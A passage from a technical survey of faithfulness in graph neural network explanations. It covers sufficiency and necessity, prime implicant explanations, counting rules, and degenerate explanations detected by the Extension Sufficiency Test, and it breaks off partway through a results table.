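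In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for very different inputs that a trained network treats almost identically. They kept the graph's edges, replaced the node features with random ones, and adjusted these by gradient descent until the activations in the network's first layer nearly matched the originals. They then measured how similar the new features were to the originals and how many nodes kept their predicted label. The table includes the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

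| Network | Cora: feature similarity | Cora: same label | PubMed: feature similarity | PubMed: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4% | 96.4% | 22.2% | 99.9% |
| GIN | 10.4% | 97.1% | 19.3% | 99.8% |
| GAT | 15.0% | 95.0% | 41.9% | 99.9% |

If the old and new features contain the same number of words, a similarity of 10% means they share only about a tenth of their words. GIN, the network designed to be injective, still kept 97% of its labels on Cora. One reason is that the layer compresses its input. Xu and colleagues show that if only $r$ independent directions of change in a layer's $d$ input features affect its activations, the other $d - r$ directions have practically no effect. With 1,433 features and 64 hidden units, at least 1,369 directions have no effect.

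These results don't refute Proposition 4, because the activations matched only approximately and the proposition counts any difference. The researchers also had to search for coordinated changes to every node to get them. But the results suggest that even when different inputs give different outputs, the differences can be too small to matter.

Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the features and searching for different edges instead, using GCN and one other network. They found only graphs whose structure was almost identical to the original, and even then about 20% of the labels changed. Networks of this kind may therefore be much more sensitive to edges than to individual words, which makes the assumption behind Proposition 4 more realistic for explanations that mark edges.

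### Five large contributions or a hundred equal ones

Azzolin and colleagues accept that one can respond to their result by giving up strict faithfulness and looking for an explanation that is faithful enough and smaller than the computation graph. How much smaller it can be depends on how much the network relies on each part of that graph.

Suppose a network's score is the sum of contributions from 100 nodes, and deleting a node removes its contribution. In a concentrated network, five nodes contribute 1.0 each and the other 95 contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 5.95. The top five contribute 5.0, or 84% of the total. In an even network with the same total, every node contributes 0.0595, and it takes 85 nodes to reach that share. Deleting any node changes the score in both networks, so a strictly faithful explanation of either one must include all 100 nodes.

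The table gives the smallest number of nodes that meets each requirement.

| What the marked nodes must supply | Concentrated network | Even network |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 100 | 100 |
| 99% of the score | 95 | 99 |
| 95% of the score | 71 | 95 |
| 90% of the score | 41 | 90 |
| The share of the five large nodes (84.03%) | 5 | 85 |
| A score of at least 5.5 | 55 | 93 |
| A score of at least 3 | 3 | 51 |

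The two networks look the same under the strict requirement but very different at 84%. The concentrated network allows a short explanation, but raising the threshold by six percentage points increases it from five nodes to 41, so its length depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

A graded definition makes this choice explicit. If $f$ is the score, an explanation is sufficient within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ when

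$$|f(G) - f(G')| \le \varepsilon$$

for every allowed graph $G'$ that keeps the explanation and changes only the complement. Strict sufficiency is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.95$, the smallest explanation has five nodes in the concentrated network and 85 in the even one.

The edges and the number of layers determine whether a network reads a node at all, but the prediction can depend on that node to varying degrees. To call the dependence appreciable, someone has to decide which output to watch, which changes to allow and how large an effect to ignore. Azzolin and colleagues recommend stricter choices for high-stakes uses and for cases where someone might tamper with the input. In the concentrated network, for example, none of the small nodes matters much alone, but together they supply 0.95, so deleting all of them changes the label if it requires a score of 5.5.

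### When only the label must hold

The last two rows of the table apply if a reader cares only about the label. If the label requires a score of 3, three large nodes guarantee it in the concentrated network, whatever else someone deletes, while the even network still needs 51 nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues point out that Proposition 4 does not cover this case, because a change in the network's confidence often leaves the most likely class the same. But strict necessity can be impossible to meet when only the label counts. With a threshold of 3, no single deletion changes the label in either network, so no explanation meets the condition that every change to it must change the label. The concentrated network has small sufficient explanations, but none is strictly faithful. Prime implicant explanations avoid the problem by requiring only that nothing can be dropped without losing the guarantee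 that the label stays the same.

### How influence changes with distance

Distance from the target node gives one indication of whether trained networks are closer to the concentrated or the even example. Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues (2025) compare the nodes that can reach a prediction with those that contribute noticeably in *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks*. They begin with an infinite row of nodes in which each layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its two neighbours' values. After $\ell$ layers, the weights on the original values follow row $\ell$ of Pascal's triangle.

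With ten layers, the central node's own value has 25% of the total weight. The two nodes two steps away have 41% between them, the two nodes four steps away have 23%, and the two at the far ends have only 0.2%. Ten of the 21 nodes within reach have no weight at all, because information that moves one step in every layer can't end up an odd number of steps away after ten layers. Finder and colleagues also plot the contributions in GCNs with 10, 20 and 30 layers, which also shrink with distance.

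Distant nodes can together have as much influence as near ones, even if each has less, because the number of nodes can grow as fast as their individual influence falls. A few nodes therefore needn't carry most of the total. In the earlier neighbourhood of 1,111 nodes, suppose each direct neighbour contributes 1, each node two hops away 0.1, and each node three hops away 0.01. The totals are 10 × 1, 100 × 0.1 and 1,000 × 0.01, so every distance contributes 10.

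Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, take both effects into account by averaging over all nodes. Their normalised range for a node $u$ is

$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_v I_{uv}\, d(u,v)}{\sum_v I_{uv}}$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the number of hops between $u$ and $v$, and $I_{uv}$ is the size of the change in the output at $u$ when the input at $v$ changes slightly. If all influence comes from direct neighbours, the range is 1.

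They compared GCN with GPS, which adds attention between all pairs of nodes to ordinary message passing. The networks had to predict the functions of peptides in one dataset, Peptides-func, and label image regions, each represented by a node, in the other, VOCSuperpixels.

| | Peptides-func | VOCSuperpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Range of GCN (hops) | 1.04 | 2.32 |
| Range of GPS (hops) | 19.08 | 9.15 |
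| Average distance between nodes (hops) | 20.89 | 10.74 |

GCN's influence stays close to each node. The range of GPS is close to the average distance between nodes, as it would be if GPS attended equally to every node, and Bamberger and colleagues suggest that its attention is fairly uniform. GPS was the best of the six models on VOCSuperpixels, so a wide range may help there, but it did worse than the local networks on Peptides-func. A wide range can therefore be useful, or it can be a sign that the network has learned little about the task's structure.

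Attention between all nodes doesn't force a network to rely heavily on distant nodes, either. Bamberger and colleagues trained a graph transformer, which uses attention instead of message passing, on Cora, and it learned a range similar to a GCN's.

The range is only indirect evidence about the size of a faithful explanation. A range of 20 could come from one distant node or from many nodes across the graph. For the peptides, the researchers also measured the range before the pooling step that combines all nodes into one prediction. Each node's representation may depend on two or three neighbours while the final label depends on every node.

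### How concentrated attributions are

Attribution methods assign a score to each node, so they can measure more directly how much a network relies on a few nodes. *Zorro*, by Funke and colleagues, provides some evidence of such reliance. Its explanations with effective counts below ten nodes kept the label in nearly all its randomised tests on Cora. Newer studies mostly examine few examples.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) focuses on four well-connected cancer genes in a biological network used as the model's input. The study uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to an input as that input moves from a baseline to its actual value. Around the gene BRCA1, the attribution was 0.047 at one hop, 0.022 at two, 0.0014 at three and 0.00013 at four. The other three genes had similar patterns. GNNExplainer,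 however, did not concentrate its scores in the neighbourhoods of these genes. The choice of explainer can therefore affect how concentrated a graph neural network's reliance appears to be.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) reduces this uncertainty by designing the network so that its attributions can be exact. Aumann–Shapley values extend the Shapley value to inputs that vary continuously. In a synthetic task about a node in a house-shaped pattern, the pattern's other four nodes had positive attributions, and most of the surrounding graph had almost no attribution. The node joining the house to the rest of the graph had a small positive value. The network clearly relied on a small part of the graph, but the task's label depends on the pattern by design, and the network was built for this kind of attribution.

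The same method gives negative values to nodes that count against a class, which complicates the idea of a share of the score. If 50 nodes contribute +1 each and 49 contribute −1 each, the total is 1, and any single positive node supplies "100%" of it. If we add the absolute values instead, the total is 99 and each node supplies about 1%, so by this measure the network relies equally on all the nodes.

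One comparison suggests that the architecture affects how concentrated the scores are. *Multi-Scale Harmonic Encoding for Feature-Wise Graph Message Passing* (2025) applies GNNExplainer to three networks that predict whether a molecule can enter the brain, and measures the concentration of the node scores with the Gini index. This index is 0 when all nodes have equal scores and approaches 1 when one node has the entire score. GCN's scores were much more even than GAT's, with an index of 0.156 compared with 0.502. The concentrated network in the additive example has an index of 0.79.

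This is weak evidence about architectures in general, because it concerns a single molecule. The networks also predicted poorly, with areas under the curve of 0.57 for GCN and 0.59 for GAT, where guessing gives 0.50. An even spread of scores from a network that has hardly learned the task may not reflect how a good network relies on its input.

### Nearly equal scores on LBAPcore and SST2

In Azzolin and colleagues' own experiments, the most direct sign that networks rely on information spread across the graph comes from two real datasets. LBAPcore contains molecules from chemical assays, and SST2 contains grammar trees of sentences that the network must classify as positive or negative. On both, the extractors of LECI and GSAT gave every edge nearly the same score, so their explanations covered the whole graph.

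An ordinary GIN without an extractor did about as well. The table compares validation scores on data like the training data with test scores on shifted data (longer sentences in SST2 and smaller assays in LBAPcore).

| Network | SST2: similar data | SST2: shifted data | LBAPcore: similar data | LBAPcore: shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 91 | 80 | 92 | 70 |
| LECI | 92 | 83 | 92 | 71 |
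| GSAT | 91 | 79 | 92 | 70 |

Selecting a subgraph brought almost no benefit, apart from LECI's three-point lead on longer sentences. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that using information from the whole graph may help on these tasks, in which case there is no good reason for an extractor to favour a small part.

They also say the extractors failed to find a sparse subgraph, which allows a different reading. When every edge has the same score, the classifier receives the whole graph, and the scores don't show which parts it uses. It could depend mainly on two or three words. GIN's similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because GIN could also be relying on a few words without marking them.

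Another experiment by Azzolin and colleagues leaves the question open. They made the extractors assign each edge either 0 or 1, which was meant to make explanations more faithful. For LECI, faithfulness on shifted data fell from 43 to 24 on LBAPcore and from 26 to 18 on SST2, while accuracy changed by no more than a point. The stable accuracy means that the label didn't require the whole graph if the new masks removed most of the edges, but it is unsurprising if they kept nearly all of them.

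The word features in SST2 come from a language model similar to BERT, which processes the whole sentence before producing a list of numbers for each word. Every node may therefore already carry information about the entire sentence. The nearly equal scores could then mean that almost any one word is enough, rather than that the network needs all of them. In that case, a one-node explanation can be sufficient but not necessary, because the remaining words can replace it.

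Researchers can distinguish a property of the network from a fault in the explanation method by keeping the method fixed and changing the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers, whose gradient explanations often look like scattered noise. They trained networks with smoother versions of ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero, and the gradient explanations became smoother. Some of the apparent noise therefore came from the networks. A comparable experiment on SST2 could replace the language model's features with features that describe each word alone. If the extractor then favoured particular words, the original features would be a likely cause of the equal scores.

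## For which tasks can an explanation be both short and faithful?

An explanation can be both short and faithful when the label depends on one small pattern, or motif, that occurs only once in the graph. A faithful explanation gets longer when the graph contains many copies of the evidence, when every node has to meet some condition, or when the label depends on a count. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues show this by treating a trained network as a rule that assigns each graph a label. Their analysis considers only changes of label, so Proposition 4 does not apply.

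### Trivial and prime implicant explanations

Let $g(G)$ be the label that a network gives to a graph $G$. A trivial explanation is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label when the network receives it alone. Formally, $R$ is a trivial explanation if

$$R \subseteq G, \qquad g(R) = g(G), \qquad \text{and no } R' \subseteq G \text{ with } |R'| < |R| \text{ has } g(R') = g(G)$$

The size $|R|$ can be the number of nodes, edges or features. If several subgraphs tie for smallest, each is a trivial explanation. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues call trivial explanations "minimal explanations" in the published version of the paper.

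A prime implicant explanation has to keep the label in many more cases. $R$ is a prime implicant explanation if

$$R \subseteq G, \qquad g(R') = g(G) \text{ for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

and no smaller part of $R$ has the same property. Someone can delete any selection of the unmarked elements, or none of them, and the label stays the same.

The definitions also use different senses of "small". A trivial explanation has the fewest elements of any subgraph with the right label. A prime implicant explanation only has to be free of superfluous elements, so one graph can have several of different sizes.

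Trivial explanations matter in practice because the training losses of GISST and GSAT favour them, at least in the idealised case described earlier. Label-based fidelity minus also gives every trivial explanation a perfect score, because it tests the explanation subgraph only in isolation.

### One motif that decides the label

Suppose a network labels a molecule mutagenic exactly when it contains an NO₂ group. For nitrobenzene, the trivial explanation is the group's three atoms and two bonds. This is also a prime implicant explanation, because adding any other part of the molecule to the group leaves the label unchanged. The explanation is necessary too, because nitrobenzene has no other NO₂ group, so deleting this one changes the label.

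Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that an explanation can be both short and faithful for any rule of the form "there are some nodes that together have property X". Such rules are called purely existential, and the presence of a motif is a typical example. If $R$ is the smallest subgraph with the property, adding other parts of the graph can't remove the nodes that have it, so the label holds. Nothing in $R$ is superfluous either, because no smaller subgraph has the same label.

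The first step of this argument can fail if the property includes a missing edge. Take a row of three nodes, A–B–C, and the property "some two nodes have no edge between them". The row has this property because of A and C. If explanations can drop edges, then A and B without their edge are also a trivial explanation. Putting the edge back gives A–B, whose only two nodes share an edge, so the label changes. The theorem therefore needs either a property that includes no missing edges or explanations that keep all edges between the nodes they mark. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) adopt both restrictions when they restate the result in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*.

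Their version also gives a stronger guarantee, because a motif that explains one graph's label fixes the label in every graph that contains it. A chemist who learns that NO₂ explains one prediction can apply this to other molecules that contain it, which is much of why such explanations are useful.

The theorem covers only graphs that contain the motif. A molecule without NO₂ is labeled "harmless", and so is every piece of it, since deleting atoms can't create the group. Any single atom is then a trivial explanation with zero necessity, because no deletion changes the label. Weinbauer and colleagues call such explanations vacuous, because any subgraph would pass the test. Their example is a single node that "explains" why a graph has no cycles. So even in a motif task, a subgraph can usefully explain only the predictions that depend on something being present.

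### Why benchmarks favour motifs

Benchmarks for GNN explanations often use motifs because researchers need to know the correct answer. Rathee and colleagues point out that true explanations are hard to collect for graphs, which are abstract, and that some researchers instead build small synthetic datasets with a planted subgraph. They then measure an explainer's accuracy by how much its explanation overlaps with that subgraph. TR3 and Motif2 work this way. A majority rule or a condition on every node would have no single subgraph to compare against.

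Even a planted motif isn't always what the network uses. In one popular benchmark, the motif is a house, a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle separately. An explainer that marks only the triangle may be more faithful than one that marks the whole house, yet it gets a lower accuracy. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that a network that has to distinguish motif A from motif B can detect only B and predict A by default, in which case no explainer should be expected to find A.

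Success on small motifs also doesn't carry over to larger ones. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that leading explainers failed on graphs whose reference explanations had many nodes and edges.

Real molecules fit the motif assumption only partly. If mutagenicity depended solely on the presence of certain groups, a mutagenic molecule could never be part of a harmless one. Weinbauer and colleagues show a counterexample in MUTAG. Of the 183 molecules they examined, 25 (14%) are contained in a molecule with the opposite label. This figure overstates the conflict with motif rules because it includes harmless molecules inside mutagenic ones, which a motif rule allows. In Mutagenicity, a larger dataset, the count is only 13 of 4,333.

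These counts use the true labels, so a network could still follow a simple motif rule and get the exceptions wrong. Some of its incorrect predictions would then have short, faithful explanations.

### One edge or all of them

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues use the simplest motif, a single edge, to show that a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness. Their rule is "the graph has an edge". In a triangle, any one edge is both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant explanation, so its sufficiency is perfect. But deleting it leaves two other edges, so the label stays the same and the deleted edge's necessity is zero. The combined faithfulness score is therefore also zero.

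Marking two edges has the same result. Only an explanation with all three edges can have a necessity above zero, so the whole triangle is the most faithful explanation. Even that scores poorly if the test picks one of the seven possible deletions at random, because only deleting all three edges changes the label. The average change is 1/7, which gives a necessity of 0.13 and a combined score of 0.23. With ten edges, one deletion in 1,023 changes the label, and the necessity is about 0.001.

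Real evidence is often redundant in this way. TNT has three NO₂ groups, so under the earlier rule each group explains the label by itself and none is necessary. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a related problem with benchmarks, where a good explainer can look weak because its output is compared with only one of a graph's several correct explanations.

The rule "no node is isolated" has the opposite difficulty. Suppose deletions can remove edges but not nodes. To guarantee the label, an explanation has to include at least one edge at every node, because otherwise deletions could isolate a node it doesn't cover. Such a set of edges is called an edge cover. Each edge covers at most two nodes, so an explanation for a graph with 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges. If the graph is a star, with one centre connected to 99 other nodes, the explanation needs all 99 edges.

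The trivial explanation of this label is still a single edge with its two nodes, as it is for "the graph has an edge", because neither node is isolated when the network receives only that edge and its nodes. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that the two rules share all their trivial explanations on every graph where they agree. If a graph satisfies both rules, the trivial explanations are its edges. If it satisfies neither, it has no edges, and the trivial explanations are its single nodes.

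A reader who sees only trivial explanations therefore can't tell whether the network checks for one edge or checks every node. Collecting explanations from thousands of such graphs doesn't help, because both rules produce the same explanations. Prime implicant explanations do distinguish the rules. In a triangle, each one consists of one edge for "has an edge" and two edges for "no node is isolated".

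Trivial explanations can also mark the wrong node. Suppose a graph has three nodes, A, B and C, and only A and B are connected. The label is negative because C is isolated. A trivial explanation can consist of A alone, since A is isolated when the other nodes are removed. The only prime implicant explanation is C. If C is deleted, the connected pair A–B remains and the label becomes positive, even though the trivial explanation A is still in the graph.

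### Sixty blue nodes and forty red

Counting rules have no motif for an explanation to mark. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues include one in their experiments through RedBlueNodes, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on which colour is more frequent. Suppose a rule of this kind labels a graph positive when blue nodes outnumber red ones, and the graph has 60 blue and 40 red nodes. We may change the graph only by deleting nodes.

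A single blue node is a trivial explanation, since one is more than zero. It reveals nothing about the other 99 nodes and would be the same whether the graph had 51 blue nodes or 99.

In the worst case for a prime implicant explanation, someone deletes every unmarked blue node and keeps all 40 red ones. The label then stays the same only if at least 41 blue nodes are marked. Marking red nodes doesn't help, so any 41 blue nodes form a prime implicant explanation, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose them.

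Deleting marked nodes can change the label only if it removes at least 20 blue nodes, leaving 40 or fewer. An explanation with 19 blue nodes therefore has a necessity of zero, whichever marked nodes are deleted.

These numbers agree with two general results in the paper:

- An explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation. In the example, this means at least 41 blue nodes.
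- An explanation has a necessity above zero exactly when it shares something with every prime implicant explanation of the graph. If 20 blue nodes are marked, only 40 are unmarked, so every set of 41 must include a marked one. If 19 are marked, the other 41 form a prime implicant explanation without any of them.

The second result, Proposition 5.4, is misworded because it mentions only the prime implicant explanations inside the marked part. As stated, it would give a single edge in a triangle positive necessity, since the edge shares something with itself. The proof correctly uses all prime implicant explanations of the graph. Both results also assume that every allowed deletion has some chance of being tested, which is not true under a small fixed deletion budget.

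The propositions establish when the scores reach their limits, but not their values between those limits. For the table, the deletion tests remove each node in the part under test with probability one half.

| Marked nodes | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 blue | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 blue | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 41 blue | 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 60 blue | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
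| All 100 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

An explanation consisting of one blue node has a sufficiency of 0.98, although it guarantees almost nothing. Random deletion removes blue and red nodes at the same rate, so blue usually keeps its majority whichever nodes the explanation marks. A high average sufficiency is therefore much weaker evidence than a prime implicant explanation.

The best explanation in the table marks all 60 blue nodes, and its combined score is about the highest this formula allows. Adding the 40 red nodes sharply lowers necessity, because deletions then remove nodes of both colours and rarely change the majority. A faithful explanation can therefore be smaller than the whole graph, but here it still has 60 nodes.

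The guarantee of 41 blue nodes also holds only for this graph. A graph with the same 41 blue nodes and 50 red ones would be negative. Weinbauer and colleagues make this point with strings of letters, where AA has more As than Bs but is part of AABBB, which doesn't.

### Copies, conditions and counts

The examples show three reasons an explanation can become long. The table compares them, using a ring of 100 nodes and 100 edges for the two edge rules.

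| Rule | Needed to guarantee the label | Needed for necessity above zero | Needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph has an edge | 1 edge | 100 edges | 100 edges |
| No node is isolated | 50 edges | 2 edges | 51 edges |
| Blue outnumbers red (60 to 40) | 41 nodes | 20 nodes | 41 nodes |

If a graph contains several copies of the evidence for its label, one copy is a sufficient explanation, but a necessary explanation must include them all. Whether this is a problem depends on the reader's purpose. One NO₂ group is enough to show why TNT gets its label, but a chemist who wants to change the label has to know about all three.

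A condition on every node has the opposite effect. In the ring, two edges are enough for necessity, because deleting both edges of one node isolates it, but the guarantee needs 50. An explanation can also meet the guarantee and fail necessity. Marking every second edge of the ring gives a prime implicant explanation with 50 edges, but the other 50 edges also cover every node, so its necessity is zero until one more edge is marked.

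When a label depends on a count, an explanation that meets both requirements has to mark more than half of the evidence, whatever the threshold. Suppose there are $n$ interchangeable pieces of evidence and the label needs at least $t$ of them. The guarantee then takes $t$ pieces and necessity takes $n - t + 1$. These numbers add up to $n + 1$, so lowering one raises the other, and the larger is always more than half of $n$. In the 60/40 graph, $n$ is 60 and $t$ is 41, so the guarantee takes 41 pieces and necessity takes 20.

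A lopsided majority doesn't change this. With 90 blue and 10 red nodes, 11 blue nodes guarantee the label, but necessity requires 80. With 51 blue and 49 red, 50 blue nodes guarantee the label and necessity requires 2. A single piece of evidence meets both requirements only when $n$ and $t$ are both 1, as with the motif that occurs once.

This limits what a better explainer can achieve. CF², from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), searches for explanations that are both sufficient and necessary and use as few edges and features as possible. This is a sensible goal for a molecule with one NO₂ group. For the ring with the rule "has an edge", only the full set of 100 edges is both sufficient and necessary.

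The rules themselves remain short. "Blue outnumbers red, 60 to 40" is easier to read than a picture with 41 marked nodes, and it contains more information. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues therefore add a second channel to the network for such rules.

### The cost of finding a guarantee

Testing whether a subgraph gets the right label on its own takes one run of the network. Testing a guarantee can take far more runs, because the label has to hold for every selection of unmarked elements. With one marked node in a graph of 100 nodes, there are 2⁹⁹ such selections. If the network is known to follow a motif rule, one run is enough, because adding more of the graph can't remove the motif. But a trained network might not follow the rule exactly, and proving that it does is itself hard.

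Results for ordinary neural networks suggest that a better search algorithm won't remove this difficulty in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a label takes polynomial time for a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. For multilayer networks, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

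*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) compares this guarantee with a weaker requirement, that the label hold only when the other inputs take fixed baseline values. Finding the smallest set that meets the weaker requirement is NP-complete. Such a set resembles a trivial explanation, so even the smallest subgraph that works alone may be hard to find. For the full guarantee with $n$ inputs, even finding a set within a factor of slightly less than $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to explain.

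It can also help to look for a set with nothing superfluous instead of the smallest one, as the definition of a prime implicant explanation allows. For decision trees, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding such a set takes polynomial time, while finding the smallest is NP-hard.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, use this approach for Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), a GNN without non-linear functions between its layers. Each word in each nearby paper adds a fixed amount to the score of every class, so the worst case is easy to calculate. An adversary would delete the unmarked words that support the predicted class and keep those that count against it. The method works as follows:

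1. Mark every word that is present in the papers within reach.
2. Unmark one word and calculate the predicted class's worst-case lead over each other class.
3. If it still leads or ties in every comparison, leave the word unmarked. Otherwise, mark it again.
4. Continue until every word has had one turn.

One pass is enough because unmarking more words can only reduce the lead. The number of operations grows quadratically with the number of words.

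In the 60/40 graph, each blue node would add 1 to the lead and each red node would subtract 1. The procedure unmarks all the red nodes, since marking them doesn't change the worst case, and then unmarks blue nodes until unmarking one more would lose the lead. Cavalcante and Rocha accept a tie, which would leave 40 blue nodes marked. Requiring a strict lead gives the correct 41.

The method requires the network to be linear. Cavalcante and Rocha suggest that other GNNs could first be approximated by an SGC, but the guarantee would then apply to the approximation, not the original network.

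## What goes wrong when a network is made to give short explanations?

When a self-explainable network is pushed hard to give short explanations, it can stay accurate while giving explanations that have nothing to do with how it found the label. Its extractor reads the whole graph, so the extractor can work out the label itself and signal it to the classifier by which node it selects. Researchers have found such explanations after ordinary training, though not in every network or on every dataset. Under weak pressure, the explanations instead include irrelevant edges that vary from one training run to the next. Other failures come from the design of particular networks and have little to do with sparsity.

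### A green node and a violet node

The classifier in a self-explainable GNN receives only the selected subgraph, but that subgraph may not contain the reasons for the label. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, give an example using a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph has red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. As in the earlier counting example, the label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph contains the green and violet nodes, so their presence gives no information about the label.

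A network can nevertheless get every label right as follows:

1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes in the full graph.
2. It selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise.
3. The classifier outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

For a graph with 60 blue nodes, 40 red nodes and a violet node, the explanation is the violet node alone. This is the shortest possible explanation, and the classifier uses only that node. But a reader would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, even though the label depends on the 100 blue and red nodes that the explanation leaves out. The explanation is degenerate, meaning that it signals the predicted label but is unrelated to how the network determined that label.

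The two colours are also interchangeable. Another network could select green for positive graphs and violet for negative ones, with its classifier's mapping from colour to label reversed to match. It would be just as accurate, but the two networks would give opposite explanations for the same prediction.

### When a signal gives the lowest loss

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that a degenerate solution can be optimal for five self-explainable methods: GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL. Their Theorem 1 makes four assumptions:

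- The graph fully determines the true label.
- There is one node for each class that occurs in every graph, such as the green and violet nodes. The paper calls these nodes an anchor set.
- The extractor is hard, so each node's score is either 1 or a fixed baseline (0 for SMGNN and CAL, the prior $r$ for the others).
- Every explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, an extractor that marks only an anchor node and a classifier that reads it can together reach the lowest possible expected loss, including penalties. The classification error is zero because the extractor passes on the correct label. SMGNN and GISST both penalise the average score, and no non-empty explanation has a lower penalty than a single node. At $r = 0.3$, GSAT's penalty of $\ln(1/r)$ per node is 1.2 for marking one violet node, compared with 72 for marking all 60 blue nodes.

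The theorem shows that a degenerate solution exists, but not that training will find it. In this example, the loss is the same for the violet node as for a single blue one, so minimising it doesn't favour the violet node.

A second theorem drops the requirement that the same nodes occur in every graph. The signals can be small subgraphs that differ from graph to graph, as long as each graph contains one assigned to its class and no subgraph is assigned to two classes. If these signals are no larger than the true explanation, they give an equal or lower loss. A penalty on size can make their loss strictly lower. For example, GSAT's penalty for marking the three atoms of an NO₂ group is three times its penalty for marking one carbon atom.

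CAL can produce degenerate explanations even though its loss has no penalty on size. It trains an extra classifier on the complement to give every class the same probability, which is meant to keep useful information out of the complement. That classifier can meet the requirement by ignoring its input, so degenerate and true explanations get the same loss whatever their sizes. Degenerate explanations are possible because the extractor has access to the full graph. A size penalty favors them when the true explanation is large.

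Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also show that someone who controls training can produce misleading explanations deliberately, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

To detect degenerate explanations, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$, deletes unmarked nodes and edges in various combinations, and runs the entire network again on what remains, including the extractor. If $f$ is the network's output and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, the score is

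$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

In the experiments, the test rejects an explanation if any of the graphs $G'$ changes the label. With two classes, it also rejects an explanation if any $G'$ leaves the network nearly undecided, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Trying every possible $G'$ is infeasible, so the test draws 50 at random. Each draw keeps each unmarked node with probability one half, then keeps each unmarked edge between the remaining nodes with the same probability. This takes 50 extra runs of the network per prediction, compared with one for fidelity minus.

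The violet-node explanation shows why the test uses the largest change rather than the average. The explanation fails when a draw removes blue's majority, and the chance of this depends on how large the majority is.

| Blue and red nodes | In one draw | In at least one of 50 draws | In at least one of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60 and 40 | 2.8% | 76% | over 99.9% |
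| 70 and 30 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 3.8% |

For the graph with 60 blue nodes, the average over many draws would suggest the explanation keeps the label 97% of the time. Using the maximum instead detects the bad explanation in about three cases out of four, but with a 70 to 30 split, the test almost always misses an equally bad explanation. EST rejected 49% of the degenerate explanations from GSAT for this dataset with 50 draws and about 65% with the largest number tried, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that explanations are faithful.

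Other tests can fail completely on the same network. Deleting edges has no effect, because the label depends only on the colours. The green node passes fidelity minus, since a graph without red or blue nodes has no blue majority and stays negative. The earlier test that swaps in another graph's complement also fails, because that graph has the same label and so the same majority colour. Tests of necessity don't help either. Deleting the violet node removes the only thing the classifier uses, so the explanation looks necessary.

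Like other deletion tests, EST can raise false alarms when the remaining graph is unlike the training data. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk so that EST misses fewer bad explanations. To measure it, they used networks whose explanations contained all the relevant nodes. These were the nodes of the majority colour in RBGV, and the digit with its surroundings in MNISTsp, a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs. EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on RBGV and between 1% and 7% on MNISTsp.

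On RBGV, the test that swaps complements rejected 76% to 93% of these explanations. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues consider these rejections mistaken, but the swap tests for a stronger guarantee than EST does. The marked blue nodes guarantee the label only within their own graph, and the swap can add red nodes.

If EST could try every $G'$, it would accept all prime implicant explanations and reject any trivial explanation that isn't also a prime implicant explanation. But it can't detect irrelevant nodes in an explanation, and an explanation that marks the whole graph always passes.

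### Results of ordinary training

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then trained three networks with their usual losses, choosing settings that favoured sparse explanations without lowering accuracy much. DIR, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover, keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The Mutagenicity molecules are the ones Ying and colleagues used, and SST2P is a version of SST2 in which every sentence has one comma and one full stop as unconnected nodes.

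| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | 59% | One red or blue node (in one run) |
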